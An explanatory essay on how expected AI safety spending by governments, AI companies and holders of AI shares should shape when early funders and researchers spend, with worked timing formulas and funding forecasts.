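# How expected safety spending by governments and AI companies affects when early funders and researchers should act

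## What a timing model calculates, and where other people's spending enters it

A timing model calculates when to use a limited stock of money or labour. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing disasters. The small donors, foundations and researchers who already work on it expect governments, AI companies and people with AI wealth to spend far larger sums later. These early funders and researchers have to decide whether to use their own resources before that money comes or keep some until afterwards.

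Some early funders already have to decide when to give. Employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say they will donate billions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) considered using savings to give more than his usual 50 per cent that year, because the projects he most wants to support may soon be limited more by capacity than by money. He also regretted not having given more to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours before a much larger foundation began to fund it.

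The simplest model has one early funder with, say, $10 million, who can spend it this year or invest it and spend it later. Much larger spenders will arrive at some later point. The model calculates how much the early funder should spend each year. If the prospect of those larger spenders shifts the best schedule toward earlier spending, the early funder should front-load.

### The quantities in the model

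Marginal value is the extra chance of a good outcome from one more unit of money or work, given what everyone else spends. If another $1 million would raise the chance that advanced AI goes well from 60 per cent to 60.01 per cent, the marginal value of that $1 million is 0.01 percentage points. The model includes other people's spending because nobody can work out what a grant adds without some idea of what would be there without it.

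Other people's spending matters because of diminishing returns, meaning each additional dollar adds less progress than the one before. Modellers often write this as progress = spending to the power η, where the returns exponent η is below 1. With η = 0.5, quadrupling spending doubles progress, and an extra dollar then adds half as much as it would have before the increase.

The deadline is the date after which safety work no longer affects the outcome, usually the arrival of very powerful AI. With a deadline at the start of 2032, a grant that bears fruit in 2033 is worth nothing. (Not everyone accepts so sharp a cut-off. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, rather than before it.)

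Since nobody knows when the deadline will arrive, a model usually includes a hazard rate, the yearly chance that it does. At 10 per cent a year, the chance that work done five years from now still comes in time is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. Time preference is how much less an actor values a result simply because it comes later. An actor with a time preference of 3 per cent counts a result worth 100 next year as about 97 today. The discount rate is the total yearly reduction from all such causes. With a 10 per cent hazard rate and a 3 per cent time preference, a result worth 100 next year counts as about 87 today, so the hazard rate acts much like an addition to time preference.

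### The spend-now-or-invest rule

Write V(now) for the marginal value of a unit this year, V(next) for the marginal value of a unit next year as it looks from today, and r for the yearly return on investments. A unit that the funder keeps becomes 1 + r units. So the funder should spend now if

V(now) > (1 + r) × V(next)

and invest if the inequality runs the other way.

Suppose a patient funder earns 5 per cent a year and thinks a dollar next year, if it comes in time, will do as much good as a dollar today. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent, waiting turns $1 into $1.05 with a 90 per cent chance of still mattering. That is worth $0.945 today, so the funder should spend. At a hazard rate of 2 per cent, waiting is worth $1.029, so the funder should invest. The break-even hazard rate is just under 5 per cent. The choice of hazard rate is a guess, however, and a single yearly figure is a crude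 substitute for the range of possible deadlines in Owen Cotton-Barratt's models.

Next year is only one of the alternatives to spending today. A funder who would rather spend today than next year might still do better by waiting three years for a special opportunity, so the rule should also compare a unit today with (1 + r)³ units in that year. A small funder barely changes the marginal value of spending, so the rule tends to favor either spending the whole budget now or saving all of it. A large funder lowers the value of this year's units as it buys more of them, and should stop when buying another unit is worth the same as saving the money. A researcher cannot save hours, but can spend an hour on training that makes later hours more productive, in which case r is the gain in productivity.

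### Why the year of the work matters

V(now) and V(next) depend on what makes the same hour of work worth more in one year than in another. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a list of these factors in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that is still useful. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster.

His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and how best to address it. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that AI was not the greatest risk, that another part of AI was the critical one, or that regulation mattered more than research. Because early work relies on poorer information, an hour of work is worth more later, other things being equal.

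Ord describes several effects that favour acting early. Course setting is work that changes the direction of the whole effort, and it is more valuable the sooner it happens because less effort is misdirected. Self-improvement covers lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as education, better organisation or political influence. Growth means turning labour now into more labour later. Ordinary investment does this slowly, taking two or three decades to double the labour one can buy. Ord thinks an early hour of movement building, or recruiting others to the cause, could well yield a hundred hours later, although fast growth can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

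He is least sure of the fourth effect, serial depth. Some work has to happen in stages, as the builders of a skyscraper must finish one storey before they start the next, and adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. But the examples he knew from business had time scales of a couple of years at most. This matters a good deal here, because a late entrant with unlimited money could mostly make up for the missed early start if safety research has to pass through two years of stages, but not if it has to pass through ten.

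Ord concluded that building general-purpose resources, course setting, self-improvement and growth should come early, and direct work on particular risks should come late. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later, and that labour spent on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If both figures are relative to an hour of direct work done later, the two uses of an early hour differ in value by a factor of a hundred. Ord offers these figures as guesses, but a difference anywhere near that size would far outweigh a 5 per cent return on investments, so a model that treats all safety spending as the same omits what may be the largest term.

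Under the rule, much of what Ord recommends for the early years counts as investment. A recruiting programme that turns one hour today into 1.3 equally good hours next year has an r of 30 per cent, and should be compared with the stock market rather than with a research grant. Advice to act early is therefore different from advice to do direct research early. Ord allows for some early research because of its side effects: it shows whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic standing, and keeps fundraising from becoming too abstract.

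Ord's essay used a longer timeline than he now gives. It relied on a survey of experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, he put his own median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years. Money that earns 3 per cent a year grows by about 43 per cent in the 12 years to 2038, whereas it would at least double over the essay's timeline. Nearsightedness should also weaken, since the threat is closer. Ord still defends slow projects because he sees only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years.

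Ord's list of ways in which early research can lose its value includes the chance that it "would have been done anyway". In 2014 he had mainstream AI research in mind, but the point also applies to late entrants. The more money they bring, the larger the share of today's projects that somebody would eventually have done without the early funder's help. The expectation of this money made Kaufman think of giving sooner, but by Ord's reasoning it counts against acting early. The two views are compatible if the early work is of a kind that later money cannot replace. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* makes a version of this argument, that only people working now can deal with near-term risks, while others can deal with future risks later.

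### Dilution, displacement and price

People use "crowding" for several mechanisms, and the mechanisms do not all push a schedule in the same direction.

Dilution is the simplest way other people's spending enters the model. My unit joins a larger total and adds less because of diminishing returns, though nobody has changed plans because of me. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* uses an extreme version, in which a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and make up half of the total, or wait until their AI stocks have grown tenfold and give $10 billion. The donors whose money has yet to arrive, with about $100 billion a year between them, also hold AI stocks, so their money grows tenfold too. The patient donor's $10 billion is then 1 per cent of a total of about $1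 trillion a year, instead of 50 per cent of this year's total.

Everyone gets the tenfold return, so it cancels out of that comparison. Giving now comes out fifty times better because the pool is $2 billion now and $100 billion later. The return cancels only if late entrants hold the same assets. The $100 billion is a forecast, and the share rule is a strong assumption because it treats each year as having a fixed amount of good to divide among that year's donors, however much they give.

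Displacement occurs when early spending leads others to spend less. If an early funder pays for $1 million of research and a government cuts its own programme by $600,000 in response, the field gains $400,000. Early spending can also lead others to spend more, which is attraction. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) calls these effects "funging" and "leverage", and illustrates them with a toy case. A charity buys $5,000 worth of magic pills, which causes the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The cost per life is $5 if only the charity's money is counted and $10 if the government's is included. Which figure is more accurate depends on what the government would otherwise have done with its $5,000, and GiveWell now estimates that explicitly instead of treating all costs alike.

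Displacement makes early spending less valuable if later spenders check what already exists before deciding what to fund. The early funder then has a reason to wait, or to choose work that later spenders would never have paid for. A model with a single decision-maker is not enough when funders react to one another in this way. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) covers the case in which they also differ in time preference.

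Price crowding happens when others bid up researchers' pay. Suppose a field has 100 qualified researchers and cannot train more within the year. If its budget doubles and the whole increase goes into salaries, the field has the same 100 researchers at twice the cost, and an early funder's $1 million pays for five researchers instead of ten. Goolsbee (1998) described this mechanism for US government research spending in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Most of that spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to pay. Price crowding gives funders a fairly direct reason to hire before later funders arrive. It gives researchers no such reason to act early, because an hour of their work produces as much as before and now earns more.

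### A lower value is not yet a reason to hurry

The rule compares the marginal value of spending now with that of spending later, and late entrants can lower both. Expecting them to make your work matter less is therefore not enough reason to do it now. In the invented figures below, the investment return is 5 per cent and a unit spent now is worth 100 when no late entrants are coming.

| Case | Unit now | Unit next year | 1.05 units next year | Better choice |
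|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late entrants | 100 | 98 | 102.9 | Invest |
| Late entrants halve the value of both | 50 | 49 | 51.5 | Invest |
| Late entrants halve only next year's value | 100 | 49 | 51.5 | Spend now |
| Late entrants halve only the value of work done now | 50 | 98 | 102.9 | Invest |

If both values halve, the funder's money can do only half as much, but this gives no reason to change when to spend it. The loss might be a good reason to move to another problem that no large actor is about to enter, but not to spend sooner. Both values could plausibly halve if results from 2026 and 2030 add to the same stock of knowledge before the deadline, because a large increase in funding in 2029 would make each result less needed. Ord's remark applies to the last row, where somebody would later have done today's project anyway.

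Late entrants are a reason to front-load only if they lower the value of later units more than the value of units spent now. Price crowding can have this effect, and so can dilution if each year's work has its own diminishing returns. Kaufman gives another reason to front-load, arguing that programmes take time to scale, so donations that help an organisation get ready to use more money are especially valuable now. Large later sums can raise the value of these early grants, since an organisation that has already hired and trained its staff can do more with the money when it comes.

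## Forecasting how much later money will come, when, and for what

To compare a unit of work now with a unit later, a funder needs an estimate of what everyone else will spend each year. Most published figures are hard to use for this because they are share values, or promises that cover several years and several causes. A pledge of $112 billion may therefore produce less safety work next year than a grant of $160 million. A timing model needs an annual dollar figure for relevant effort, which counts spending or labour only to the extent that it bears on the problem in question.

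### What specialist funders spend now

The largest specialist funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

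Much of this money will reach its recipients over several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these commitments total about $138 million, but they fund only about $58 million of work a year. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is partly conditional. Resolution describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs.

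Coefficient is growing this fast partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. The 2026 figure partly reflects that forecast, so it would be a poor estimate of what the field would have spent if nobody had expected new donors.

### Governments

In October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million ($800 million) of AI funding. The part closest to AI safety research is an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), that is about $161 million, almost exactly the size of the grant to Resolution. Assuming the institute spends it over four years, the increase is about $40 million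 a year.

The rest of the package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber defence, a chip design academy, investment in robotics companies and money for regional mayors. How much of this is relevant depends on what a funder supports. Someone who pays for alignment research can ignore nearly all of it, but the £165 million is highly relevant to a small biosecurity foundation.

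Other governments are harder to forecast. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere have had a hard time keeping staff, so a public budget can overstate the work it pays for. But governments could also spend far more than any donor. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich points out to Berger that public treasuries hold vastly more than even the largest philanthropic sums under discussion. A reasonable forecast for the US or the EU would start from what their safety bodies spend now and add a small chance that spending becomes many times larger. Total public spending on AI would be a poor starting point because most of it, like the chip academy, may have little to do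 with safety.

### AI companies

AI companies may already spend more on their own safety staff and computing than philanthropists spend on AI safety in total, but outsiders can only guess at the amount. Reuters reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year. Spending 1 per cent of that on safety would come to $120 million a year, and 5 per cent would come to $600 million, well above Coefficient's commitments for 2025. The right percentage depends partly on what counts as safety, since work that makes a model follow instructions reliably is both safety research and product development. A forecast should count only the growth in this spending as late money, because companies are already spending some of it.

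Companies often support outsiders with products instead of cash. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), Nvidia's $250 million for UK safety researchers is computing capacity spread over five years, about $50 million a year, from cloud partners it has not yet named. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 each, in credits for the company's own model-training service. The $1 billion in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* covers subsidised access to cybersecurity models, along with training, technical support and partnerships, for the defenders of essential services. That may be useful, but funders of alignment research should count very little of it as future funding for their field.

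OpenAI and Anthropic will also give up to £200 million in model credits to the new British biosecurity laboratory. Anyone who adds government and company announcements together could easily count those credits twice.

### Wealth held in AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025 per cent of the holding. Its giving is growing quickly. Reich mentions a pledge to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which would be only 0.6 per cent of the holding.

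Safety is one of several causes this money will support. The OpenAI Foundation's three initial priority programmes include life sciences and AI resilience, which means technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The foundation is also giving $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

Anthropic's wealth became partly spendable when the company listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out the charitable promises attached to those shares:

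- Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 5 per cent of the company, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company for each 50 per cent rise in its value above a set baseline. Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving the money away.
- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion. The company matches these pledges, three shares for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff, which would add about $53 billion. Both estimates assume a price of $95 a share.
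- The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

At $83 a share, the fund, the employees' pledges and the match come to about $136 billion, and the founders' pledge brings the total to $248 billion. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's holding gives $415 billion, close to the $400 billion that Berger used in July. These totals change with share prices. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, and its value has since tripled without the founders promising anything more.

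Most shareholders cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, although the restriction could end sooner, after the company's first-quarter results. The founders cannot sell for up to 365 days, but some of their shares could be released after around 180 days.

### Turning a pledge into relevant effort

A chain of multiplications converts a headline into a yearly figure:

relevant effort per year = amount pledged × chance it is paid × share paid out each year × share for safety × overlap with one's own work × cash value of each dollar of support

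If the founders kept their pledge, paid out 5 per cent a year and gave 20 per cent of that to AI safety, the field would receive $112 billion × 5% × 20% = $1.12 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. This figure assumes that the support is all cash and all overlaps with the early funder's own work. Every percentage is also an assumption, and the result is sensitive to each.

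| One change to the assumptions | Relevant effort per year |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.12 billion |
| The share price halves | $560 million |
| Only a 50% chance that the founders keep the pledge | $560 million on average |
| Payout of 1% a year | $224 million |
| Payout of 10% a year | $2.24 billion |
| 5% goes to safety | $280 million |
| 50% goes to safety | $2.8 billion |
| A quarter overlaps with one's own work | $280 million |
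| Half comes as credits worth 50 cents on the dollar | $840 million |

The payout rate is disputed. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and modelled spending of 10 per cent a year, which is the source of the widely repeated figure of about $40 billion a year for all causes. Berger thinks 10 per cent is "not a crazy assumption" but that a single figure greatly understates the range of outcomes. Reich replies that in earlier waves of wealth even rich people gave only about 1 or 1.5 per cent a year.

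Reich's rate, however, measures how fast rich people give away their wealth, while Ransohoff's measures how fast charitable capital reaches working charities. The founders' money has to go through both steps, and many donors pause between them, for example by using a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose the charities later, with no deadline. Such funds hold over $300 billion in the US and pay out around a quarter of it a year, according to Fortune (2026). Reich puts the industry's figure at 15 to 20 per cent and adds that it is an average without fund-by-fund accounts, so it could combine donors who empty their funds in a few years with others who leave the money there for a lifetime.

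Suppose the founders move 10 per cent of their original pledge into donor-advised funds every year, and the funds pay out 20 per cent of their balance every year. Ignoring investment gains, charities receive 2 per cent of the pledge in the first year, 3.6 per cent in the second and 4.9 per cent in the third. If a fifth of that goes to safety, safety receives $448 million, $806 million and $1.09 billion in those years. So even donors who give quite fast would take about three years to reach the 5 per cent in the illustration.

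Reich also gives a reason to expect donors to give faster than in the past. People who believe that AI will transform the world within ten or twenty years have reason to spend before it does, and many of the new donors work at companies whose leaders make similar predictions.

The 20 per cent figure for safety is no firmer. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for AI safety, and it has cared about the subject for a decade. Even so, it has promised future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Anthropic's own recent giving is less focused on safety. Canelakes lists $200 million for research on AI and the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, $50 million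 for Bay Area charities and $40 million for Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last, 9 per cent of the $440 million total, is plainly about safety. The company's giving may be a poor guide to its founders', but a range from about 10 to 50 per cent seems easier to defend than any single number.

How much the founders' giving overlaps with an early funder's depends on what the early funder supports. Someone who supports METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and declines money from AI companies and their executives, should expect little of the founders' money to reach the same organisation directly. Someone who funds alignment research at universities should expect more overlap. Berger expects well under half of the new donors to defer to existing organisations such as his own, so they will not all follow one adviser.

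Credits are worth what the recipient would otherwise have paid for the same service. A lab that planned to spend $200,000 on computing and receives $1 million in credits saves $200,000 in cash. It can use the other $800,000 in credits for experiments it didn't think were worth their price. Because credits can't pay salaries, they are less likely than cash to bid up researchers' pay. They may also make an extra researcher more valuable if the shortage was of people rather than computing.

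### The forecast that counted on FTX

In October 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer estimated the funds available at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion of Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks. Excluding his money reduces the estimate by 53 per cent, to $15.3 billion.

The $32.3 billion estimate was wrong because more than half of the money belonged to one person. The forecast needed a separate case in which that person's money disappeared. A margin of error around the total would not have helped much, because a range of plus or minus 25% runs from about $24 billion to $40 billion, and the actual figure was far below that.

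The collapse also did more damage than the loss of future funding alone. Organisations had relied on promised grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, and some grants were clawed back after they had been paid. Jeff Kaufman, whose case for giving early rests on the new Anthropic money, told Transformer that donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not be at risk of clawback even if the whole industry failed. If he is right, the worst outcome this time is that the money never comes.

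However, the funding is more concentrated than it was in 2022, because all of the $415 billion above depends on two companies in the same industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. A fall in AI shares would cut the value of the founders' pledge, the employees' match and the OpenAI Foundation's assets at the same time, and might also reduce Nvidia's giving. Adding more pledges of this kind to a forecast therefore raises the total but does little to reduce the risk of a shortfall.

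### Stating the size and date as ranges

Forecasters should estimate the chance that the money never comes separately from how much will come if any does. A 75 per cent chance of $280 million a year has the same average as a guaranteed $210 million, but the two can lead to different spending schedules because of diminishing returns. An early funder might put a 25 per cent chance on the founders' pledge producing almost nothing for safety, and then estimate how much it would produce otherwise.

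Each factor in the estimate of size has a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that there is about an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between the low and the high. The values below are assumptions for one early funder, with all support treated as cash.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the pledged shares | $56 billion | $112 billion | $224 billion |
| Payout per year | 1.25% | 5% | 20% |
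| Share for safety | 8% | 20% | 50% |
| Overlap with one's own work | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

The middle values multiply to $280 million a year. Multiplying all the lows gives $7 million and all the highs $11.2 billion, but that range is too wide, because four independent guesses are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. A spreadsheet can draw each factor at random several thousand times, multiply the draws and find the middle 80 per cent of the results. If the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, meaning that half and double the middle value are equally likely, a shortcut is to take the logarithm of high divided by middle for each factor, square these logarithms, add them, and take the square root. This gives the logarithm of high divided by middle for the combined estimate. Here that ratio is about 6.9, so the range is from about $41 million to $1.9 billion a year.

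The range widens when factors rise and fall together. If AI shares are expensive when donors expect rapid change and hurry to give, a high share value makes a high payout more likely. With those two factors fully linked, the same method gives a range of about $26 million to $3 billion. If several funding sources hold AI shares, the spreadsheet should draw one price movement for the industry and apply it to all of them, because their holdings also tend to rise and fall together.

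An early funder could forecast the date separately, giving a 10 per cent chance that the new money reaches half of its eventual yearly level by the end of 2027, 35 per cent by the end of 2028 and 65 per cent by the end of 2030, with the remaining chance split between later and never. These numbers are guesses too, but known delays constrain them. The founders' selling restrictions can last until November 2027, and the donor-advised fund example took two or three more years to build up. Grantmaking can be quick. Coefficient went from a first conversation to a confirmed $160 million for Resolution in six weeks, so delays are more likely to come from the donors' decisions and the hiring that follows a grant. Berger considers the pace in the early years especially uncertain.

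A timing model can then draw an arrival date and a yearly amount together many times, instead of using one average path that may never occur. Some of the guesses can soon be checked. The OpenAI Foundation's giving for 2026 will show whether it kept its $1 billion pledge, and Anthropic has said it will publish more in the coming months about how its fund is governed. After the selling restrictions end, the most informative number will be how many shares the founders have given away. If that is under 2 per cent of the pledge by the end of 2028, the low payout rates should get more weight, however high the share price is.

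## Calculating what later money does to the value of work today

Jeff Kaufman bases his case for giving early in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* on a simple example. Suppose you have $200,000 for a project that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. He compares giving it all now with giving half now and half next year, so the two plans differ only in when the second $100,000 is given. That $100,000 would increase this year's funding by 9 per cent, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but next year's by only 1 per cent, so he expects it to do more good now.

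### When each year counts separately

Comparing percentages makes sense if a project's progress each year depends on the logarithm of that year's funding. Every 10 per cent increase in funding then adds the same amount of progress, whether it costs $100,000 or $1 million. This is a case of yearly returns, the assumption that each year's effort has its own diminishing returns. A gift's total gain is the sum of the increases it causes in the two logarithms.

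| When you give | This year's funding | Next year's funding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All now | $1.2 million | $10 million | ln(1.2) = 0.182 |
| Half each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million | ln(1.1) + ln(1.01) = 0.105 |
| All next year | $1 million | $10.2 million | ln(1.02) = 0.020 |

Giving everything this year does about nine times as much as giving everything next year. Front-loading is best here because others will give $9 million more next year. If they gave $1 million in both years, an even split would be best, at 0.191 compared with 0.182 for giving everything in either year. A much richer donor would also start with this year, but only until this year's funding reached $10 million, and would then divide the rest evenly between the two years.

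### When only the total counts

Under pooled returns, only the total effort before the deadline matters. Your gift raises the total from $11 million to $11.2 million whichever year you give, so the gain is ln(11.2/11) = 0.018 either way. If others were going to give $1 million each year, the gain would be ln(2.2/2) = 0.095. The extra late money therefore cuts the value of your gift by about four-fifths, but it doesn't make giving early better than giving late. Waiting is better if you can earn interest, since $200,000 that grows to $210,000 joins the same pool a year later.

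Both calculations use the same forecast and the same curve, and differ only in whether they take the logarithm of each year's funding or of the total. So expecting much more money later justifies giving now only if a funder has some reason to think that each year's effort counts separately.

Hiring is one such reason, because a project that receives $10 million next year may find only enough good people to spend $3 million of it well, and it cannot use the rest to hire people this year. Kaufman puts more weight on how long programmes take to scale. When a reader asked how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls, he replied that his argument was more about smooth funding, which projects can usually use better. For example, if a project can at most quadruple its spending in a year, an extra $200,000 now lets it use an extra $800,000 of next year's money.

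The result is similar when research has to happen in stages, or when the deadline is uncertain and so may come before the later money does.

These reasons apply to some kinds of work much more than others. If someone will need the result of a self-contained experiment in 2031, it hardly matters whether it is run in 2027 or 2029, so pooled returns seem more accurate. Yearly returns seem to better describe building a research group, or a line of research in which each project depends on the last.

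### How fast other spending has to grow

Suppose now that returns are yearly and that unspent money earns a return r. With the rule "progress = spending to the power η", one more unit in a year when total spending is S adds ηS^(η−1). The funder should spend now if V(now) > (1 + r) × V(next). Writing G for next year's spending by others divided by this year's, and treating the funder's own budget as small, this becomes

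G^(1−η) > 1 + r, or G > (1 + r)^(1/(1−η)).

With η = 0.3 and r = 20 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.2^1.43, or about 1.30. Spending now is better than waiting a year if others' spending will grow by more than 30 per cent over that year.

| Growth needed for spending now to win | r = 5% | r = 20% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns (η close to 0) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| η = 0.3 | 7% | 30% | 78% |
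| η = 0.5 | 10% | 44% | 125% |
| η = 0.7 | 18% | 84% | 286% |
| η = 0.9 | 63% | 519% | 5,667% |

A higher return raises the threshold because waiting pays more. A higher η raises it because a crowded year then reduces the value of the funder's money by less. Kaufman's tenfold increase (growth of 900 per cent) exceeds the threshold everywhere except in the bottom right corner, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the logarithm.

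The η in this formula has to describe diminishing returns within a year. If returns depend only on the total a field has ever spent, they don't affect timing, however steeply they diminish. Someone who thinks that money in one year can make up for most, but not all, of a shortfall in another can use an η closer to 1.

A return of 20 per cent is high for ordinary savings but not for the people and foundations discussed here. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the available assets of Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, rose by roughly 50 per cent in the two years to the end of 2025, or about 22 per cent a year. This growth comes from a boom in technology shares, so it would be risky to assume that it will continue.

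Safety funding has grown much faster than the threshold. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments rose by 109 per cent from 2024 to 2025 and are on track to rise by at least another 185 per cent in 2026. However, the rule depends on future growth, and funding may not keep growing this fast.

The table uses the earlier illustration in which the Anthropic founders' money reaches safety through donor-advised funds, with all other relevant spending held at $1 billion a year and η set to 0.3. The last two columns give the value of a dollar set aside today relative to a dollar spent today, before adjusting for the deadline.

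| Years waited | Others' spending | Value at r = 5% | Value at r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | $1.45 billion | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 2 | $1.81 billion | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | $2.09 billion | 0.69 | 1.03 |

A funder who earns 5 per cent a year should spend now. A funder who earns 20 per cent loses by waiting one year but gains slightly by waiting three, because others' spending grows by 45 per cent in the first year but only 25 per cent in the second and 16 per cent in the third. The speed of the increase matters more than its size. At η = 0.3 and a 20 per cent return, even a tenfold increase favours spending now only if it takes less than about nine years.

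The formula also refines an earlier argument for giving sooner. Will MacAskill's draft estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* puts the figure at 30 to 50 per cent, partly on the grounds that philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI. That is enough to favour giving now if returns are logarithmic, but at η = 0.3 funding has to grow considerably faster. If AI shares double in a year, total funding must grow by 169 per cent for giving now to match waiting. If the other donors hold the same shares, the doubling supplies 100 percentage points of that growth, and new donors must raise the doubled total by a further 35 per cent.

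### Whether large funders have already closed the gap

One commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* doubted that such a gap would exist. Funding connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, was about $900 million a year. If all of it rose tenfold, it would reach $9 billion in 2026, or 3 per cent of Anthropic's $300 billion valuation at the time. The commenter's main objection was that large funders, mainly Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, should ideally have planned ahead, moving money between years until an extra dollar was worth about the same in every year. Their predictions could be wrong, but the commenter would find it a bit surprising if they were so wrong that the value of an extra dollar fell significantly from 2025 to 2026.

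In Kaufman's example, someone who controlled all $11 million would give $5.5 million each year, and your $200,000 would then do as much good in either year. If the money could earn a return, that person would let spending grow at the threshold rate, at which a dollar spent and a dollar invested are worth the same. A small funder who expects spending to grow much faster than that should therefore ask why the large funders haven't already spent more.

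Global health gives the best test so far. On 18 December 2025, two weeks after Kaufman's post, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommended charities for 2026. Seven months later it raised this to $1 billion, largely because it now expected more money in later years from Good Ventures and others. It explained in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that its expectations had "shifted a lot in just a few months" because they depended on the value of very volatile assets. It also halved its bar, the minimum good per dollar it must expect from a grant.

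Coefficient estimates that a marginal dollar bought about twice as much in December as it did after July. It attributes the fall to the expected money, faster AI progress and Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster. The commenter thought a fall like this would be surprising, but it doesn't refute the reasoning, because Coefficient moved spending forward within months of expecting the money, as the objection says a large funder should.

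The episode also gives a rough estimate of η. GiveWell raised $307 million from other sources in 2024. If it raises that much again, the larger commitment increases its total by a factor of 2.7, from $482 million to $1.31 billion. Coefficient's bar fell from about 9 to about 4.5 in GiveWell's units, and Coefficient expected the new money to bring GiveWell's bar closer to its own. If the value of GiveWell's marginal grants also halves, η is 1 − ln(2)/ln(2.7), or about 0.3. But GiveWell had lowered its bar only from 8 to 6, which would make η about 0.7. Both figures are crude, because a bar also reflects the money a funder expects in later years. Safety research may have a lower η than either, since it is harder to expand than deliveries of vaccines and bed nets.

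Large funders might leave a gap even without surprises, because much of the expected money belongs to Anthropic shareholders who can't sell yet. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) argues that funders with cash should spend on their behalf in the meantime.

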